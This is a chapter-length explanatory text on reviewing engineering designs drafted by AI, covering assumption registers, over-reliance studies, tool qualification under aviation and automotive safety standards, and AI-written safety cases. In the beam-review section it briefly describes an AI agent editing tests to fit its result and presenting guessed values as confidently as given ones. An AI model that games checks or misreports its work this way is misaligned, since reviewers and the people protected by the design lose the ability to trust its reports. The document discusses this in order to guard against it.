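### Asking a model for its assumptions

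A user can also ask a model what it assumed. But the answer is new text, and the model may leave out choices it didn't mention when it made them. In the benchmark by Somasekharan and colleagues, models told to look for gaps still missed many.

It is more reliable to ask the model to list the origin of every value in the file. The model then has to attribute each number, boundary condition and choice of equation to the request, a named document, a calculation or its own judgement. An ordinary program can compare this list with the file and report any value that has no entry. The program can't tell whether the stated origins are true, but an engineer can look up the documents and go straight to the values that the model chose itself.

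Stating the intended physics before writing the file also helps. In the MOOSE study, this step alone raised the models' scores. An engineer can also make the same request several times, in separate conversations or with different models, and compare the files. Where the files differ, the request probably left something unspecified. The two graphene models, for example, used different activation energies. But the comparison won't reveal an assumption that all the models share, such as the straight-line force in the sled models.

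Another technique is to imagine that the design has already failed and explain why, which project teams call a premortem. For the tank, the instruction could be: "It is a year from now and the liquid has boiled over. Describe five different ways it happened, and name the false assumption in each." Dewar and colleagues recommend something similar for finding hedging actions, because planners think more concretely about a failure when they treat it as certain. Asking for several explanations matters because, as Leveson notes, people often stop searching once they have found one possible cause. If the answers resemble the HAZOP worksheets, many will be invalid, so someone who knows the system has to sort them.

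A second model can act as a critic. In the carbon-storage study, the reviewer found all 12 files that contradicted the request but approved only one of the 12 valid files. Rather than letting every objection stop the work, it is more useful to have the critic suggest assumptions the design may depend on, which an engineer can then accept or reject.

The order of work matters too. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) asks whether a hazard analysis drafted by AI narrows an engineer's thinking to the hazards it already contains. A simple precaution is for the engineer to write a list before reading the model's. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many assumptions remain unfound. Suppose the engineer lists 12, the model lists 10, and 6 appear on both. If the lists were independent, the total would be about

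12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the lists contain 16 different assumptions, so about four would still be missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because obvious assumptions tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

The combined list can then go to someone who had no part in the design. Dewar suggests telling this person that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites the newcomer to add something that seems obvious but is missing. He reports that this reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions.

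### An assumption register for the tank

An assumption register is a table that records the assumptions the team found and who will test each one. It can be short because it needs only the assumptions the design depends on. The following register for the tank is an invented example. "Source" means where the assumption came from, and the date is the deadline for the test.

| Assumption | Source | Consequence if false | Test | Owner | Date |
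| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The liquid is safe up to 90 °C | The original request | The temperature limit is too high to prevent harmful vapour | Check the data sheet for the exact liquid | Process chemist | 19 October 2026 |
| The steam valve closes when power fails | Chosen by the language model | The liquid could reach 90 °C in 15 minutes | Cut the power with the steam supply isolated | Electrical engineer | 2 November 2026 |
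| Liquid always covers the sensor | Unstated, found with STPA | The controller heats a nearly empty tank | Drain the tank with the steam isolated and check that the level switch shuts the valve | Process engineer | 9 November 2026 |
| A running stirrer motor means moving liquid | Unstated, found with FMEA | Part of the liquid overheats away from the sensor | Compare temperatures at the top and bottom with the stirrer on and off | Maintenance lead | 16 November 2026 |
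| The delay is at most 18.3 s | Calculated; the measured curve gave 16.5 s | The phase margin falls below 60° | Repeat the measurement on the installed tank | Control engineer | 23 November 2026 |

Passing a test doesn't close a row permanently. If the plant switches to a thicker liquid, the owners have to repeat the tests for the safe temperature, the stirring and the delay. If someone replaces the steam valve, the electrical engineer has to cut the power again.

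## Human review and acceptance under safety rules

Each test in the tank's register has an owner, but someone also has to review the whole design and decide whether to accept it. If an AI system wrote the design, the reviewer usually gets a finished document without the work that led to it.

The AI's report on the 6 m beam above the glass partition might contain a drawing with fixed ends, a coloured stress plot, a mesh refinement study, and the conclusion that the beam sags 2 mm into an 8 mm gap. A reviewer can check all of this and find nothing wrong. The report doesn't show that the request never specified how the ends were supported and that the language model chose fixed ends. It also doesn't show any failed runs, or any tests that the agent edited to fit its result. A junior engineer who was unsure about the joint might pencil a question mark next to it, but a language model can write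 a guessed value in the same confident prose as a value from the request.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of mistake that people make with automated advice. In an error of commission, they follow advice that is wrong, such as the 2 mm figure. In an error of omission, they miss a problem that the system didn't flag, as when the report never mentions vibration and the reviewer doesn't think of it either.

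### Engineers choosing between brackets

In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) tested how people with engineering training respond to advice that is sometimes wrong. Most of the 90 participants were students, and only five were working professionals. All had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics.

Each participant was shown 30 pairs of jet-engine brackets and asked to pick the better bracket in each pair. The screen showed 3D models, the simulated displacement under load, a graph of each bracket's performance, and a suggestion that supposedly came from an optimisation model. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves. Fifteen were right and six were wrong. In the other nine pairs, neither bracket was better overall, so the suggestion was arbitrary.

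In the first experiment, 33 people weighed mass against displacement. In the second, 57 people also had to consider printing time, and some of them saw an example design meant to explain the suggestion. The table gives the median participant's result.

| | Two aims | Three aims | Three aims, with example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a right suggestion | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Rejected a wrong suggestion | 83% | 67% | 83% |
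| Followed an arbitrary suggestion | 78% | 45% | 44% |

The participants did not trust the advice blindly. They ignored about a quarter of the good suggestions, and the example made no detectable difference. Some of these decisions may reflect a reasonable preference, because the participants tended to favour stiffness, while the researchers ranked the brackets as if every aim mattered equally.

The arbitrary suggestions had a strong effect when there were two aims and none when there were three. Nobody predicted this from the general idea that harder choices make people rely on advice. Each participant also received only six wrong suggestions, so one different answer changes their score by 17 points.

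Everyone in the study received suggestions, so it can't show whether the advice helped. Someone who followed every suggestion would have picked the better bracket 71% of the time, slightly less than the median participant's 75 or 76%. Nandy and colleagues cite two earlier studies that compared work with and without AI assistance. The assistance improved drone designs, but in a truss design task it appeared to hurt teams that were already performing well.

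The wrong suggestions were also fairly easy to catch because the screen showed the mass and displacement of both brackets, whereas the beam's reviewer has no graph of the real joint.

### Students who stopped at a plausible answer

In *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering*, Swenty, Dymond and colleagues (2026) had 194 students solve structural problems by hand and then, about a week later, solve them again using only AI tools. On moments of inertia, 20 to 29% of the hand-worked answers were right, compared with more than half of the AI answers. Results for shear and moment diagrams were mixed.

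In a concrete beam design, nearly 90% of the AI answers were right for every part except the effective depth, which is the distance from the compressed face of the beam to the centre of the steel bars. Only 9% of the answers had the right effective depth. Swenty and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the students may have made wrong assumptions. That is plausible, because the effective depth depends on the bar size and on how much concrete covers the steel.

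The students also explained how they decided an answer was correct and stopped prompting. Among second-year students, 40% relied on trust or faith and fewer than a third on handwritten work. Among fourth-year students, 27% relied on trust and 46% on handwritten checks. The exercise was optional extra credit, so the students had less reason to check their answers than an engineer who signs a drawing. They had also seen the problems before, which may account for some of the improvement.

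### Supervising an agent at work

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) is the study closest to industrial practice. At the jet-engine division of GKN Aerospace, an agent prepared load data for a structural analysis. It read the company's written procedure, adapted to the data, and ran the company's verified tools, while an engineer reviewed its plan and results. The input differed from the usual data in format, units, naming and method, which would have made an ordinary script fail.

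All ten repeated runs met criteria that experts had set, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, and only two engineers took part. Because the agent's results were right, the runs are also weak evidence of how many wrong results those engineers would have caught. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that removing the routine work can leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role.

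### Evidence from other professions

Most evidence on over-reliance comes from outside engineering:

- Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs with AI help. Those with a lower-quality AI were less likely to accept its choice automatically.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.
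- The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a study in which access to AI advice that was often wrong cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%.

These results may overstate the problem for engineers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the AI's output.

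The recruiters' result still matters for engineering, because it concerns what happens as tools improve. If an AI makes 10 errors in 100 designs and the reviewer catches 80% of them, two get through. If a better AI makes only 4 but the reviewer relaxes and catches 25%, three get through. (These numbers are invented.)

### How a draft can narrow a review

*The Competence Shadow* describes four ways in which reading an AI's hazard analysis first could make an engineer find fewer hazards. The AI's draft defines what counts as a hazard. Checking its entries takes time the engineer could have spent looking for missing hazards. An engineer who finds something the AI left out may doubt the finding. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

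*The Competence Shadow* treats these effects as factors that multiply. Suppose a machine has 100 hazards. The AI finds 50, an engineer working alone finds 70, and their misses are unrelated. If each of the four effects reduces the engineer's ability to find further hazards by a fifth, the engineer keeps about 41% of that ability (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
| --- | --- |
| Engineer alone | 70 |
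| Both work separately, then combine their lists | 50 + 0.7 × 50 = 85 |
| Engineer starts from the AI's list | 50 + 0.7 × 0.41 × 50 ≈ 64 |

When the engineer sees the AI's list first, the two together do worse than the engineer alone. For the pair to do better, the combined factor would have to exceed 0.57, so each effect could lower it by no more than about 13%. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has measured these factors in a real hazard analysis. Its figure for the share of effort engineers spend verifying what the AI found, 60 to 70%, is the author's own estimate.

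The remedy has experimental support, though mostly from outside engineering. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem. For the beam, a reviewer could read the connection drawing and write down an expected sag before opening the AI's report.

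### When a tool needs qualification

Because reviewers can miss errors, safety standards require the team to assess what would happen if a tool made a mistake and whether a later step would catch it. If no later step would, the team has to qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it can be trusted for that use.

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-330 covers the tools used to develop and check it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper with no official force, sets out the decision roughly like this:

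1. Does the team use the tool to show that it has met one of the standard's objectives? If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Could the tool put an error into the software? If so, the team has to qualify it, unless someone verifies its output independently of the tool.
3. Could the tool only fail to detect an error? The team then has to qualify it unless someone independently verifies its output and confirms the activity that the tool replaced or shortened.

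A compiler, which turns source code into a program the aircraft's computer can run, could easily introduce an error, but projects usually don't qualify it because they test the finished software anyway. By contrast, a tool that writes source code for the most critical software has to meet 76 qualification objectives if nobody compares the code with the design. Most tools only check things and have to meet 14 objectives, none of which require evidence of how the developer built the tool.

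Verifying the output removes the need to qualify the tool, but the output still has to meet the standard. In a mailing-list message, *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the safety specialist Ladkin points out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, has over 50 documentation requirements for software. He thinks code "developed" by a language model can't satisfy the standard, and that model output saying the documents had been produced would carry no weight. This is one expert's opinion, but it fits the logic of DO-178C. A team may use a language model to draft code if people do all the required verification, which is often most of the work.

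IEC 61508 sorts tools by how they can affect the final system. UL (2024), a safety certification company, describes three classes. A T3 tool produces something that contributes to the running software. A T2 tool does not, but it can fail to reveal a defect. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, does neither. Teams have to justify their choice of tool, and for T3 they also need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. The same language model would be T3 when it writes control code and T2 when it writes the tests.

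### One structural model, checked and unchecked

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, combines ratings of tool impact and tool error detection into a tool confidence level (TCL), where 1 is the best. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool's errors cannot affect safety and TI2 otherwise. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that an error will be prevented or detected, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.

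| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 requires no qualification, and the other two do.

The standard doesn't cover steel beams, but its reasoning works for them. If an AI writes the structural model for the beam above the glass, a wrong model could lead to broken glass over people's heads, so the impact is TI2. The rest depends on the checking:

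| What happens after the AI delivers the model | Detects the wrong supports? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second engineer calculates the sag from the connection drawings without seeing the AI's file, and a crew measures it under a test load before fitting the glass | Almost certainly | TD1, so TCL1: no qualification |
| An engineer repeats the calculation using the AI's list of assumptions | No | TD3, so TCL3: qualification |
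| A manager reads the report and approves it | No | TD3, so TCL3: qualification |

The review in the middle row is easy to mistake for full checking because an engineer spends hours on it and the two results agree. But the repeated calculation reuses the assumption that the ends are fixed without checking it.

An engineer can fully check one beam in minutes with the hand formula. For a whole aircraft wing, full checking could use up most of the time that the AI saved. Qualifying the AI instead would be hard with current language models, because they can produce different files from the same request and a supplier can replace the model at any time. The Forum for Aeronautical Software also notes that people must use a tool as intended in its qualification, but users can ask a language model for almost anything in ordinary language. A narrow harness with a fixed model version and a short list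 of permitted tasks would be easier to qualify.

*The Competence Shadow* argues that qualification covers a tool's outputs but not their effect on the reviewer, and proposes qualifying the whole workflow. Under such a rule, an AI might be acceptable if engineers write their own hazard list first, but not if they start from its draft.

### Impact, autonomy and observability

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, also classifies the use of a language model rather than the model itself. It rates each use by its potential impact, the model's autonomy, and how well people can observe the model's output. It then compares ways of reducing the risk with those that engineers already use for traditional automation.

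Observability adds something to a plain count of reviewers. A language model that renames the parts in a drawing produces changes that anyone can see. If it summarises 300 pages of test reports, a missing failure leaves no trace in the summary. The same engineer might review both for an hour and could reasonably vouch only for the first. (These two examples are not from the paper.)

Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but pose significant risks without safeguards. They also warn against rejecting the tools without good reason, which the bracket experiment suggests engineers do.

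### Safety arguments written by AI

For many critical systems, the developer has to present an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the heated tank, one branch might read:

- Claim: the liquid never exceeds 90 °C because the sensor is uncovered.
- Reason: a level switch shuts off the steam before the liquid drops below the sensor.
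- Evidence: a drain test in which the switch worked.

A defeater is a fact that would undermine the argument. Here, the crew may have done the drain test with water, while the real liquid is sticky enough to jam the switch. A language model can write the three lines above just as well without knowing what was in the tank.

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for evidence that language models are fit for this work. They found 14 publications, of which eight described a study of how well the models performed. They identify three kinds of study:

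- Some quizzed the model about the notation of assurance arguments. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing the notation doesn't make someone able to judge safety.
- Others tested whether the model could reproduce an argument, or a list of defeaters, that people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and completely matched more than half of those on the human list. The examples predated the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating them. They were also small academic examples that lacked much of what real certification needs.
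- A third kind compared models or prompts with each other, which can show which is best but not whether any is good enough.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that the tools remain "experimental" and that the studies had not shown them to be effective. They also doubt the savings, since thinking takes most of the effort and automation mostly removes typing. The models in those studies are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how 2026 models perform. The criticism of the methods still applies, because a newer model could pass the same quiz without being any more useful on a real aircraft.

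They also ask what an AI should be compared with. If a model has learned common patterns of failure, a printed checklist of those patterns might help engineers as much as the model does. They call for experiments on how well people supervise an AI, because that is a different task from writing the argument oneself.

Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, replies that language models can draft such documents if developers restrict them to verifiable sources. That should reduce invented evidence, but it wouldn't help with the sticky liquid, because the drain test is a real source whose record may omit the problem.

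### The case for an AI reviewer

Human reviewers also miss things, since few can keep a long safety case in mind. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents. According to a presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025), such cases are often informal and error-prone, and language models can analyse them with little effort. A model can compare every stated limit with test results hundreds of pages away, and repeat the comparison after each revision.

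Raeisdanaei and colleagues add that a language model may counter an engineer's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one's own design works. Some evidence supports this. AI models exposed human errors in both the mechanics benchmark and the published factory simulation. In the student experiment, some participants noticed their own mistakes when they compared the two solutions.

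This argument is strongest when the engineer completes an analysis before asking the AI to find gaps in it. *The Competence Shadow* calls this human-initiated exploration. The AI's list can't limit the engineer's first search because that search is already finished. The engineer may still dismiss a good suggestion or lose time on bad ones, like the false alarms in the carbon-storage study, but the analysis keeps its original findings.

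The case for AI review doesn't justify removing the human reviewer. Even if an AI finds more errors than a person, the two together will usually find more than either would alone, provided each reviews the work before seeing the other's list of errors. NASA's concern about supervision is about people checking an AI's work, while the case for AI review is mostly about an AI checking people's work, so the two are easier to reconcile than they seem.

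### Who answers for the result

The rules for aircraft software place responsibility on the company that applies for approval. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C and DO-330 as one way to comply with its regulations. An applicant who uses them is responsible for carrying out the planned activities and producing records that show it met every objective. The document is older than today's language models, but the applicant has the same responsibility no matter who or what drafted the records.

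Rules for AI are still being developed. Ladkin describes a new international document, ISO/IEC 22440, on using neural networks in safety-critical systems, and *The Competence Shadow* notes that one of its annexes covers qualifying AI tools. NASA has added guidance on AI to its software assurance handbook, covering development through retirement. The guidance defines an agentic system as one that acts autonomously "within defined authority", so someone has to decide what the agent may do before it starts.

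Pradas-Gómez and colleagues based the requirements for their agent on the AI policies of aerospace and automotive certification bodies and on other literature. Engineers must review the agent's plan and sign off its output. The agent may organise the work, but verified tools must do the safety calculations. Every file must be traceable to the step that produced it, and the versions of the model and tools must be recorded, so the person who signs can check how the work was done as well as the finished report.

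US state laws generally require a licensed engineer to take charge of a building's structural design and seal the drawings. A licensing board can discipline that engineer but not a language model. *AI vs Hand Calculations*, an article in the structural engineering magazine STRUCTURE, tried ChatGPT several times on each of five problems. It similarly recommends using AI as an assistant for particular tasks rather than letting it work alone from start to finish, though this is one article's view and not an official position.

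An engineer's signature protects people only if the engineer had time to check the work. A careful review of the 200 or so rows from the HAZOP system in the previous section takes ten hours at three minutes a row. If the schedule allows only two hours, the engineer has 36 seconds per row to decide whether the hazard is real, whether its safeguard would work, and what the row leaves out.
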